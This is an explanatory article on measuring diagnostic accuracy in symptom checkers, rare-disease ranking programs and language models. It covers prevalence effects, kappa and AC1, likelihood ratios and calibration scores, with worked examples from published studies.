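### The same checker when the disease is rare

Nearly half of the study's 24 vignettes were positive by design, but endometriosis is much less common among real users. The paper cites estimates of 10% to 15% for women of reproductive age, and the share would be lower in a broader group that included, for instance, women past the menopause. If 10,000 people use the checker, 2% of them have endometriosis, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the checker flags 164 of the 200 people with the disease and about 1,508 of the 9,800 without it. Of the 1,672 people flagged, about 10% have endometriosis.

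| Share of users with endometriosis | 46% (the vignettes) | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 37% | 10% |
| Negative predictive value | 85% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Agreement for a tool that always says no | 54% | 90% | 98% |

Percent agreement hardly changes, although nine out of ten positive results are now wrong. A tool that always gave a negative result would agree with the reference in 98% of cases, 13 percentage points more than the checker, but would never detect the disease. The negative predictive value is 99.6%, but a person already has a 98% chance of being free of the disease before using the checker.

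The positive predictive value of 10% is very uncertain because there were few vignettes. It would be between 2% and 3% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the bottom of their intervals, and about 31% if both were at the top. Sensitivity and specificity may also change with the population. Many people in a broad group have no symptoms and are easier to rule out than a woman with pelvic pain from another cause. If this raised specificity to 95%, the positive predictive value would be 25%.

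Davies and colleagues describe a screening questionnaire for cervical myelopathy with a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity of 67.3%, measured among patients at a neurosurgical clinic. They also cite a survey of randomly chosen people aged 40 to 80, in which two of 183 had the disease without knowing it. At that prevalence, only about 3% of the people the questionnaire flagged would have the disease.

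Measuring sensitivity well enough to predict such results takes many more cases than these studies had. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 250 people with the disease. If 2% of the population has it, they must recruit about 12,000 people. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues name small samples as one of the three main faults of symptom checker studies.

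### Easy negatives

True negatives can inflate accuracy even when a disease isn't rare. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool for medical learners and clinicians* tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 cases with four possible answers each. The model chose the right answer in 49% of cases, but the paper also reports an accuracy of 74%, which comes from treating each of the 600 options as a separate decision. A wrong choice then counts as one false positive, one false negative and two true negatives (the other wrong options, which the model didn't choose), so it earns half marks. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 62.5%. Kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, is 0.32.

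In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a language model read 303 hospital admission notes and marked which of about 400 possible signs and symptoms each patient had. It agreed with a physician on 99.3% of the labels. But the published rates imply that only about 1% of the labels applied, so a program that marked nothing would have agreed about 99% of the time. When the model did mark a symptom, the physician confirmed it in 68% of cases, and kappa was 0.69. The model was still nearly as good as a human reader, since two physicians also agreed on 99.3% of labels, with a kappa of 0.73.

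### High agreement with a low kappa

Some statisticians consider it a defect that kappa falls as prevalence falls. A 1990 paper called it a paradox that two sources can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa when nearly all the cases fall into one category. In the example with 2% prevalence, chance would produce agreement in 82% of cases. The checker's 85% is about three points better, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.14.

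The same paper described another paradox. For the same overall agreement, kappa can be higher when the two sources differ in how often they report the disease. Suppose 70 of 100 patients have a disease. One tool flags 70 patients, 55 of them correctly, so it misses 15 patients and raises 15 false alarms. Another flags only 40, all correctly, and misses 30. Both agree with the reference in 70 cases, but the first has a kappa of 0.29 and the second 0.44. The second tool is not necessarily better, because it misses twice as many patients. Kappa doesn't distinguish a missed disease from a false alarm, so sensitivity and specificity are more informative when one source is the reference diagnosis. Kappa is better suited to comparing two sources when neither is the reference, such as two doctors.

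Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give a real example of the first paradox. Three evaluators read 57 clinical trials and recorded whether each had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues conclude that kappa is misleading in this case and suggest using Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88.

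Their counts also support the opposite conclusion. One evaluator classed four trials as community trials, another classed six, and the third classed none. If all three agreed on 48 of the 57 trials, they classed all 48 as the common type, and only one trial can have been classed as a community trial by two evaluators. A kappa near zero therefore fairly describes how well the evaluators could tell the two types apart.

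### Gwet's AC1

AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, has the same form as kappa but a different correction for chance:

AC1 = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *g* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the average of the two sources' rates of positive answers. The formula assumes that raters are sure about some cases and guess yes or no with equal probability on the rest. Only the guesses can produce agreement by chance, and they do so half the time. Gwet estimates the share of guessed cases as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is close to 1 when about half the answers are positive and close to 0 when nearly all the answers are the same. The correction for chance agreement can therefore never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

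The main argument for AC1 is that it stays close to the agreement clinicians see. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-authored, pairs of raters diagnosed personality disorders in the same patients. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1. The paper argues that poor reliability scores undermine clinicians' confidence in a diagnosis, so a measure should not produce them when raters almost always agree.

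Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's correction for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), because it is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of positive answers would disagree. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement. As a disease becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. They give an example in which two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and never say no to the same case. Their agreement is 80%, the lowest possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

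The endometriosis checker shows the same reversal. On the vignettes, its kappa was 0.66 and its AC1 was 0.67. At 2% prevalence, kappa falls to 0.14 while AC1 rises to 0.81, although nine in ten of the checker's positive results are wrong. The tool that always gives a negative result has a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.98. Gwet's assumption is reasonable for two psychiatrists who both know what a schizoid personality looks like but rarely see one. It fails for a tool that gives negative results because it can't detect the disease, since AC1 is calculated as if uniform answers were a sign of certainty.

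Kappa has a weakness too. Its values depend on how common the condition is in each study, so researchers can't reliably compare them across studies, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two measures. For a single disease, publishing the four counts is better still, since readers can then calculate any measure themselves. Geijer and colleagues, and Vach and Gerke, agree that the Landis and Koch labels don't apply to AC1, which usually produces higher values than kappa.

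### Ada and the psychotherapists

*Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders*, the study of 49 psychotherapy patients, also used AC1. Its 51% match rate for Ada's first suggestion includes matches with any of a patient's diagnoses, and patients had two on average. Some match rules were also generous. For example, either "agoraphobia" or "panic disorder" counted as a match for agoraphobia with panic disorder.

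The paper also reports results for the three most common groups of disorders, and the table gives those for Ada's first suggestion. The published rates are enough to estimate how many patients had each disorder, and then to calculate kappa and the agreement for a tool that gave everyone the same answer.

| Disorder group | Patients who had it | Agreement with therapist | Agreement if every patient got the same answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AC1 | Kappa |
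|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 31 | 65% | 63% | 65% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Anxiety disorders | 24 | 53% | 51% | 21% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Somatoform disorders | 9 | 82% | 82% | 22% | 95% | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Somatoform disorders involve distressing physical symptoms, and the study also counted conditions such as fibromyalgia and irritable bowel syndrome among them. Ada found only two of the nine patients in this group, although it looks best here, with 82% agreement and an AC1 that the paper rates as good. A tool that never suggested a somatoform disorder would have had the same agreement and a slightly higher AC1, 0.78. The paper acknowledges that the low base rate may have inflated the specificity and the AC1.

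Sensitivity was low partly because the comparison used a single suggestion from Ada, which was bound to miss one disorder whenever a patient had both depression and an anxiety disorder. Specificity also has a narrower meaning than usual, because the study excluded anyone whom the therapists did not diagnose with a mental disorder. Its negatives for anxiety were people with some other disorder, so the results can't establish whether Ada would flag a healthy person.

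### Two tools and a rheumatologist

*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Mobile AI-Based Symptom Checker* (Knitza, Tascilar and colleagues, 2024) tested Ada and Rheport, a German online questionnaire for deciding how soon someone should see a rheumatologist. The 600 patients were waiting for a first appointment at three rheumatology centres, and 214 of them turned out to have an inflammatory rheumatic disease, such as rheumatoid arthritis. Rheport's result counted as positive if its score reached a threshold, and Ada's if it suggested any inflammatory rheumatic disease, even the wrong one.

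The trial's kappas of 0.15 and 0.08 measure agreement between the two tools, not agreement with the doctor. The first kappa uses Ada's top suggestion and the second uses all of Ada's suggestions. Two good tools would have agreed, so these low values mean that at least one was poor. A high kappa would not have proved that both were good, because two tools can make the same mistakes. The table below compares the tools with the rheumatologists' diagnoses, using kappas calculated from the published rates.

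| 600 rheumatology patients | Rheport | Ada, first suggestion | Ada, any of up to five | A tool that always says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 52% | 66% | 0% |
| Specificity | 47% | 68% | 54% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 48% | 44% | none flagged |
| Agreement with rheumatologist | 52% | 63% | 58% | 64% |
| Kappa with rheumatologist | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |

Rheport did little better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 39% had an inflammatory disease, compared with 36% of all patients in the trial. Counting all of Ada's suggestions instead of just the first raised sensitivity by 14 percentage points and lowered specificity by the same amount. These results are much more precise than Flo's because the trial included 214 patients with an inflammatory disease, which narrowed the confidence interval for Rheport's sensitivity to 55% to 69%.

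The patients were hard to sort because their doctors had already suspected an inflammatory disease in all of them. The paper cites a study in which experienced rheumatologists identified only 14% of cases correctly from the medical history alone. Specificity might be better among the general public, most of whom don't have aching joints, but the disease would also be much rarer, which would lower the positive predictive value.

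### A kappa of 0.9 at a student health centre

The highest kappas come from *Web-based triage in a college health setting* (2006). A university's online triage system recorded 1,290 encounters in its first four months, and the researchers analysed 59 students who had requested an appointment by email and then received treatment at the health centre. Kappa was 0.89 between the system's classification and the centre's diagnosis, 0.94 between the student's chief complaint and the system's classification, and 0.91 between the chief complaint and the diagnosis.

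Chambers and colleagues treat this study as the one exception to the poor diagnostic accuracy they found elsewhere, and suggest that the students' common, uncomplicated complaints made the task easier. Broad categories may also explain the high kappas. A complaint such as a sore throat isn't a diagnosis, so the two can agree almost perfectly only if the categories are broad enough to group "sore throat" with "tonsillitis". The system and the clinician would then simply have agreed that the problem was in the throat. The student's own complaint also matched the centre's diagnosis slightly better than the system's classification did, so there is no sign that the system added anything to what the student had typed.

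*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) compared chatbots' and doctors' diagnoses with the same reference diagnosis for 120 patients with lung complaints. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis in 65% of cases, Microsoft Copilot in 63% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 48%, while the physicians' primary diagnosis matched it in 91%. With many possible diagnoses, few of these matches would have occurred by chance, so plain percentages are less misleading here than for a single rare disease.

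## Likelihood ratios

The endometriosis checker's positive predictive value falls as the disease becomes rarer among its users. A likelihood ratio separates the strength of a result from the prevalence of the disease. It is the number of times more often a result occurs in people with a disease than in people without it. A tool that answers yes or no has one ratio for each answer:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

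negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, the checker flagged 9 of the 11 vignettes that GPs considered a strong match for endometriosis, and 2 of the other 13. The positive likelihood ratio is (9/11) / (2/13), or 5.3, and the negative likelihood ratio is (2/11) / (11/13), or 0.21. A positive result was about five times as common among the strong matches as among the other vignettes, and a negative result about a fifth as common. A ratio of 1 would mean the result carried no information.

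### From prior odds to posterior odds

The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of endometriosis before she uses the checker. Her prior odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. A positive result multiplies these odds by 5.3, giving 0.59, which is a probability of 0.59/1.59, or 37%. A negative result lowers her probability to about 2%. A common mistake is to multiply the probability itself by 5.3, which would give 53% here and more than 100% for a woman with a prior probability of 20%.

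The 37% matches the predictive value in the earlier table because both come from the same four counts. The ratio is more convenient because it can be combined with each woman's own prior. If a doctor thinks a woman with years of pelvic pain has a 40% chance of endometriosis, a positive result raises it to 78%. Vignette tests seldom require this reasoning. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, classified 180 vignettes by the main type of reasoning they required, and only 17 mainly required combining prevalence with likelihood ratios.

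The checker's ratio is also very imprecise. The 95% interval around 5.3 runs from about 1.4 to 20, so a positive result could raise a 10% prior to anywhere between 14% and 69%. The PCOS checker missed none of its 12 positive vignettes, which makes its negative ratio 0. Taken literally, that ratio means a negative result would rule out PCOS in any woman, however strongly her doctor suspected it. If the checker's true sensitivity were 76%, the bottom of its interval, the negative ratio would be 0.32.

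### Prevalence and the people tested

Likelihood ratios are often described as independent of prevalence. If the endometriosis study had used 26 negative vignettes instead of 13, with the same mix of complaints, the checker would have flagged about four of them instead of two. Its positive predictive value would have fallen from 82% to 69%, but its positive likelihood ratio would still have been 5.3, because the ratio's numerator is calculated only from people with the disease and its denominator only from people without it.

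The ratio depends on who those people are. The women in the negative vignettes had other complaints, such as constipation, although some also had a few symptoms of endometriosis. Suppose all 13 vignettes had instead described women with fibroids, which can also cause pain and bleeding between periods, and the checker had flagged six. The ratio would fall to 1.8, and a positive result would raise a 10% prior to only 16%.

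The likelihood ratio also depends on how severe the disease is. The GPs who wrote the positive vignettes had instructions to include specific features that made endometriosis the most likely cause. If the checker flagged only half of a group of women with milder disease, its ratio would be 3.3, and a positive result would raise the probability of endometriosis from the 10% prior to 27%.

In practice, prevalence and the mix of patients tend to change together. A higher proportion of patients at a specialist clinic have the disease, and their cases are often more advanced. The patients without it are also harder to distinguish from those who have it, since GPs have already dealt with the obvious alternatives. In the rheumatology trial of Ada and Rheport, where doctors already suspected an inflammatory disease in every patient, the positive ratio for Ada's first suggestion comes to only 1.6.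 A ratio from one setting may therefore be unreliable in another, even after adjusting the prior.

### Ratios for thousands of diseases

Single findings also have likelihood ratios, and some tools combine them to rank diseases. One is LIRICAL, a program for diagnosing rare genetic diseases, which Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020) describe in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*. The user enters the patient's findings as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and can add the patient's genetic variants. For each of the 7,623 diseases in the HPO database, LIRICAL calculates a ratio for every finding, multiplies the ratios together, and multiplies the result by the disease's prior odds. It gives every disease the same prior probability, 1 in 7,623.

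The numerator of each ratio is the share of people with the disease who have the finding. For example, 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1 had seizures, so the numerator for seizures in that disease is about 4%. If the database has no frequency for a finding, LIRICAL assumes 100%. For a finding that occurs in 20% of patients, this makes the ratio five times too large.

A patient's findings often don't exactly match those listed for a disease, so LIRICAL has rules for near matches. If the patient has a cataract and the disease causes a particular kind of cataract, the program uses the frequency of that kind. If the patient's finding is more specific than the one listed, it gets a share of the listed frequency. For example, if a disease makes 72% of patients faint and the vocabulary has three kinds of fainting, each kind gets 24%. A finding in a part of the body that the disease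 isn't known to affect gets a ratio of 1/100, and one that the database explicitly excludes gets 1/1,000. Robinson and colleagues chose these last two values rather than measuring them.

One of their examples is a simulated patient based on a published case of ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome, a rare disorder that affects movement and the blood. The patient has five typical findings, one unrelated finding (severe short-sightedness) and a variant in the gene responsible. The combined ratios below are converted from the logarithms in the original figure.

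| Candidate disease | Combined ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome | 4.4 million | 99.8% |
| Spinocerebellar ataxia, autosomal recessive 7 | 250 | 3.2% |
| Oculodentodigital dysplasia | 8.6 | 0.1% |

A likelihood ratio of 250 would be overwhelming evidence in an ordinary clinic. Here it raises the probability to only about 3%, because the prior odds are 1 to 7,622.

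Robinson and colleagues tested LIRICAL on 384 published case reports. Using only the patients' findings, it put the correct disease in its top three in 43.7% of cases, against 35.3% for Phenomizer, an older program that measures the similarity between sets of HPO terms. The 43.7% is the relevant figure for an aid that works from symptoms alone. The abstract reports 92.9%, which LIRICAL reached with genetic data. Most of the improvement comes from the gene, since a single suspicious variant can have a likelihood ratio of almost 37,000.

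### The average disease as the comparison

The denominator of each ratio should be the share of people without the disease who have the finding. Nobody knows this share for thousands of findings, so LIRICAL estimates it from its own database. Robinson and colleagues assume that everyone tested has some genetic disease and that all the diseases are equally likely, so the denominator is the average frequency of the finding across the other diseases. In their example, a finding occurs in 13 of the 7,622 other diseases. If every patient with any of those 13 diseases had it, the average would be 13/7,622, or 0.17%, and a disease that always causes the finding would have a ratio of 586.

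LIRICAL calculates the denominator by averaging a finding's frequency over all 7,623 diseases, including the one under test, which avoids a separate calculation for each disease. This changes the ratio very little for most findings but a lot for very rare ones. If a finding occurs in only one disease, the true denominator is zero and the finding should prove the diagnosis. With LIRICAL's approximation, the ratio is 7,623, which raises the equal prior of 1 in 7,623 to only 50%.

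A larger problem is that a clinic's patients are not spread evenly across diseases. Suppose that 80% of people with disease D have a certain finding, and that its average frequency across the diseases in the database is 4%. The likelihood ratio is 20. But if 40% of the clinic's other patients have the finding, the ratio there is 2. With a prior of 1%, the posterior is about 17% using the first ratio and 2% using the second. The 4% and 40% frequencies can both be correct. If the database has 100 other diseases, and the finding occurs in every patient with any of four of them and in nobody with the remaining 96, its average frequency is 4%. If those four diseases account for 40% of the clinic's other patients, 40% of those patients will have the finding.

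Sample output in LIRICAL's documentation gives obesity a likelihood ratio of 62.6. Even if every patient with the disease were obese, a ratio that high would require the average frequency of obesity across the database to be 1.6% or less. In a clinic where 15% of the patients without the disease were obese, the ratio could not exceed 6.7. Robinson and colleagues recognise that short-sightedness, scoliosis and acid reflux are common enough to be coincidental, and leave the clinician to judge whether such findings are relevant.

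The assumption that everyone has a genetic disease is reasonable for patients whose doctors have ordered genome sequencing, but it would be a poor one for a public symptom checker, since few of its users have such a disease. The denominator is also easy to misread. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* describes it as the frequency in "the background population", although it comes from the same database of rare diseases as the numerator.

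Equal priors are easier to correct than the denominator. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, extended LIRICAL so that clinicians can raise the prior for a group of diseases they suspect. By then the database had 8,297 diseases, each with a prior of about 0.012%, and a setting of 5 multiplied the prior of the chosen diseases by about six. In tests on 787 case reports, the correct diagnosis moved up the list. This was almost certain to happen, because the tests raised the prior only for groups that included the correct disease. The tests therefore measure only how much a correct suspicion helps. Beckwith and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect suspicion could move the correct diagnosis down the list.

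### Overlapping findings

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. This means that, within each group, having one finding does not change the chance of having another. Symptoms often do not meet this condition.

Suppose nausea occurs in 50% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, and the same is true of vomiting. Each symptom has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the symptoms were independent within each group, both would occur in 25% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, for a ratio of 25. But they usually occur together. If both occur in 40% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, the true ratio for the pair is 5.7, so the second symptom adds almost nothing. With a prior of 10%, the posterior should be 39%, but multiplying the two ratios gives 74%.

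This can happen in practice. *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* describes a patient with a variant of uncertain importance in the gene *ARID1B*. The seven findings entered into LIRICAL included both "aspiration" (food or liquid entering the airway) and "recurrent infections due to aspiration", which nobody can have without aspiration. LIRICAL ranked the gene first with a probability of 96%, and the paper cites this as further support for reclassifying the variant as probably harmful. Genetic data also contributed to the probability, so the effect of the overlap is unknown. If the redundant finding had multiplied the odds by five, removing it would lower the probability to 83%.

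The independence assumption also fails in the denominator. The people without a given disease include some with closely related diseases, who tend to have several of the same findings at once. Multiplying the findings' separate average frequencies treats them as randomly scattered across the database, and so underestimates how often they occur together. In another of Robinson and colleagues' simulated cases, Marfan syndrome has a probability of 100% and Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome, which involves the same gene, has 99%. The combined ratio for Marfan syndrome is about 6,400 times the other. If the patient had exactly one of the two, the probability of Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome would be about 0.02%. The two are still in the right order, so a test that scores only rankings wouldn't detect the problem.

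Some later tools adjust for this kind of error by weighting the evidence. *CAVaLRi* extends LIRICAL's method to patients with many recorded findings. It calculates separate likelihood ratios for symptoms, genetic variants and inheritance within the family, and learns from solved cases how much weight to give each.

### A counting method against language models

Multiplying clues as if they were independent can still rank diagnoses well. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 719 questions from US medical licensing exams, each with five possible diagnoses. The method counts how often each diagnosis is named near each of the patient's symptoms in a huge collection of text, and uses these counts in place of frequencies among patients. It then multiplies the results for each diagnosis and picks the one with the highest product. It needs no average disease as a comparison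 because it only compares the five options with one another.

They compared the method with language models trained on the same or similar text. Guessing would score 20%.

| Text collection | Counting method | Language model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B) | 47.3% |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) | 50.8% |

The gaps between the counting method and the models are too small to be reliable with 719 questions. But a method with no medical reasoning did about as well as two language models, so simple associations between words could account for much of those models' scores. This explanation can't be extended to stronger models, since GPT-4 had already done much better on licensing questions in Ziaei and Schmidgall's 2023 test. The counting method also used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out five clues from each question. When a weaker model picked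 the clues, the method's score on Dolma fell to 44.0%.

One of the published examples shows the independence problem. A woman has myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. Three of her five clues are "muscle weakness", "diminished motor strength" and "difficulty climbing stairs", so the method counts nearly the same fact three times. It still chose the right answer, but such repetition makes a method overconfident. It gave its top answer a probability above 99% on 27% of the questions, and was right on only 59% of those.

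### Language models on rare diseases

In rare disease diagnosis, language models compete with LIRICAL and other programs that work from HPO terms. Exomiser, which many genetics laboratories use, scores similarity instead of using likelihood ratios, so its results are only indirect evidence about likelihood methods.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, gave the same 5,213 solved cases, without any genetic data, to Exomiser and seven language models. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6% and 36.8%. The models are now old, and the input suited Exomiser because each case was a list of HPO terms that software had turned into a short text. Several of the researchers belong to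 the Monarch Initiative, which develops Exomiser.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026) used newer models and separated the cases by rarity. "Ultra-rare" means affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. The table gives the share of cases in which each system ranked the correct diagnosis first.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
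| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that scores overlapping HPO terms | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

The large language model was clearly ahead on the less rare diseases. On the ultra-rare ones it scored close to the overlap program, but its 22.4% leaves out 90 of the 939 cases because it returned no usable answer for them, and those cases were harder than average. The small model almost never got an ultra-rare disease right. Exomiser scored well below its result in the study by Reese and colleagues, who accepted a broader disease group as correct when the exact subtype depended on the gene.

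Curators build the database's disease profiles from published cases, many of which are also in the test set, and this favours the ranking programs. Jiang and colleagues removed any finding from a disease's profile if its only source was the publication that described the test patient. The overlap program's score of 25.6% includes this correction. Under a stricter one, its score fell to 5.2%, below the large language models. The true figure is probably between the two. Language models may have a similar advantage, since their training text can include the published case reports.

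In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared LIRICAL with other systems, including their own language model, RaDaR. On RareBench, a set of 1,196 cases described in HPO terms, LIRICAL ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than any other system. Two language models were more accurate than LIRICAL when the first five suggestions were counted, gpt-oss at 55.0% and RaDaR at 53.9%. RaDaR also had the best top-5 accuracy on the cases from Reese and colleagues, at 48.2%. That lead is fragile, because Exomiser had reached 46.3% with only three suggestions in Reese and colleagues' own run.

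The same study suggests that language models do worse with lists of HPO terms than with full text. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy on patient records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital was 66.9% when it read the full text and 35.1% when it received only the HPO terms that software had extracted from the text. Accuracy fell by at least 28 points at two other hospitals. Some of the loss came from extraction errors and some from details that the vocabulary doesn't capture. A ranking program can't use those details, so its strong results on coded cases are weak evidence of how it would do with a doctor's notes. Language models can also do poorly with full text. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), which took its cases from real clinical notes, found that they did much worse on rare diseases than earlier work had reported.

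The two kinds of system also fail on different patients. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system built around language models never considered the correct diagnosis for 340 RareBench patients. LIRICAL ranked it among its first 30 suggestions for 183 of them and first for 35. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a language model put the correct disease first in 18% of the cases that Phenomizer got wrong. Choosing whichever of the two was right for each patient would have raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the better one alone. A real method for combining them would gain less because it has to choose without knowing the answer.

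## Probabilities that tools attach to diagnoses

LIRICAL combines its likelihood ratios into a posterior probability for each rare disease. Symptom checkers and chatbots also attach likelihoods to the diseases they list, and people act on them. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, point out that a 91% probability of cancer calls for different action from a 54% probability, even though cancer is the top diagnosis in both cases. Top-k accuracy doesn't measure whether these probabilities are right, so a tool can score well even if they are misleading.

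### Percentages, words and ranks

Some tools state a percentage. The symptom checker in *Enhancing patient care with AI agents* responded to fever, cough and fatigue with 70% for the common cold, 20% for flu and 10% for COVID-19. Ada gives the proportion of people with the same symptoms who are likely to have the condition, according to *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?*. In an App Store review, one user recalled being told that eight out of ten people with similar symptoms had a cold. Fraser and colleagues note that Ada's algorithm is a Bayesian network, so this figure is presumably the network's estimate rather than a count of earlier users.

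Other tools use words such as "likely", which readers interpret differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has language models turn eleven such expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers, and compares these with what people mean by them. To score a tool that uses words, researchers first have to assign a number to each word, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) does for models that answer questions about medical images. The score then depends partly on the numbers they choose. If they set "likely" at 70% and the tool is right in 85% of the cases it calls likely, it will seem underconfident.

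A tool can also rank diagnoses without giving probabilities. The disease in first place may then have a probability of 90% or 12%, and the reader can't tell which.

A stated probability also differs from a likelihood ratio, which measures how far a finding should shift the odds. The stated probability already includes a prior, so it depends on assumptions about who uses the tool. Suppose 1% of a symptom checker's users with chest pain have a blood clot in the lung, and it correctly gives one of them a 10% probability. In an emergency department where 5% of such patients have a clot, the probability for a patient with the same symptoms should be about 37% if the symptoms are equally strong evidence in both places, but the tool would still show 10%.

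### Calibration and scoring rules

A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the diagnoses turn out to be right. Of all the diagnoses to which it gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually take the probability of each case's first diagnosis and sort the cases into bins, such as 60% to 70% and 70% to 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

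ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − mean stated probability|

The Brier score and the logarithmic score judge each case separately, without bins. In both, lower is better. With *p* for the stated probability that the diagnosis is right, and *y* equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *y*)²

logarithmic score = mean of −ln(probability given to what happened)

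If a tool gives a diagnosis probability *p* and the diagnosis is wrong, the probability it gave to what happened is 1 − *p*. A tool that gives a wrong diagnosis a probability of 100% therefore has an infinite logarithmic score, however good its other answers are.

Suppose two tools each get 6 of 10 cases right. The first attaches a probability of 60% to every diagnosis, and the second attaches 95%. The first tool's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The second's is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36. The table adds a third tool, which also gets 6 cases right. It attaches 80% to five diagnoses, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right.

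| Stated probability | Cases right | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Always 95% | 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.23 |
| 80% or 40% | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

All three tools have the same top-1 accuracy. The third is the most useful because its probabilities help a user decide which answers to trust, but its ECE is no better than that of the tool that always assigns 60%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as *ViSTA* (2026) notes.

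*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) includes a baseline that ignored the patient and always returned the same probabilities for the possible actions. Its ECE was 0.009, which is almost perfect. Its Brier score was 0.730, barely better than the 0.750 for giving every action the same probability. The best Brier score, 0.610, came from Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Yet Jev was only fourth of five models at choosing the right action. (These Brier scores add up the errors over all the options, so they run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with those in the table.)

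### The mean probability of the known diagnosis

A simpler score is the average probability that a tool gives to the reference diagnosis, with higher values counted as better. This score rewards overconfidence. Suppose a set of symptoms means pneumonia in 60% of patients and bronchitis in the other 40%. A tool that gives exactly these probabilities averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A tool that always gives pneumonia 100% averages 60%, although it is wrong for 40% of patients. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.40 against 0.24 for the first tool. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true estimate gives the best expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper, and the mean probability is not.

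The mean also doesn't reflect how a tool spreads the rest of its probability. Two tools may both give 50% to pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, but one may give the other 50% to pneumonia, while the other gives 5% to each of ten diseases. The two diseases are tied in the first tool's list, whereas pulmonary embolism is well ahead in the second's. The Brier score over all the options is 0.50 for the first and 0.275 for the second, but the logarithmic score, like the mean, doesn't separate them. It also matters which diseases receive the remainder. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of models that read medical images as well as text, found that several models put substantial probability on clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when their lists included a plausible one.

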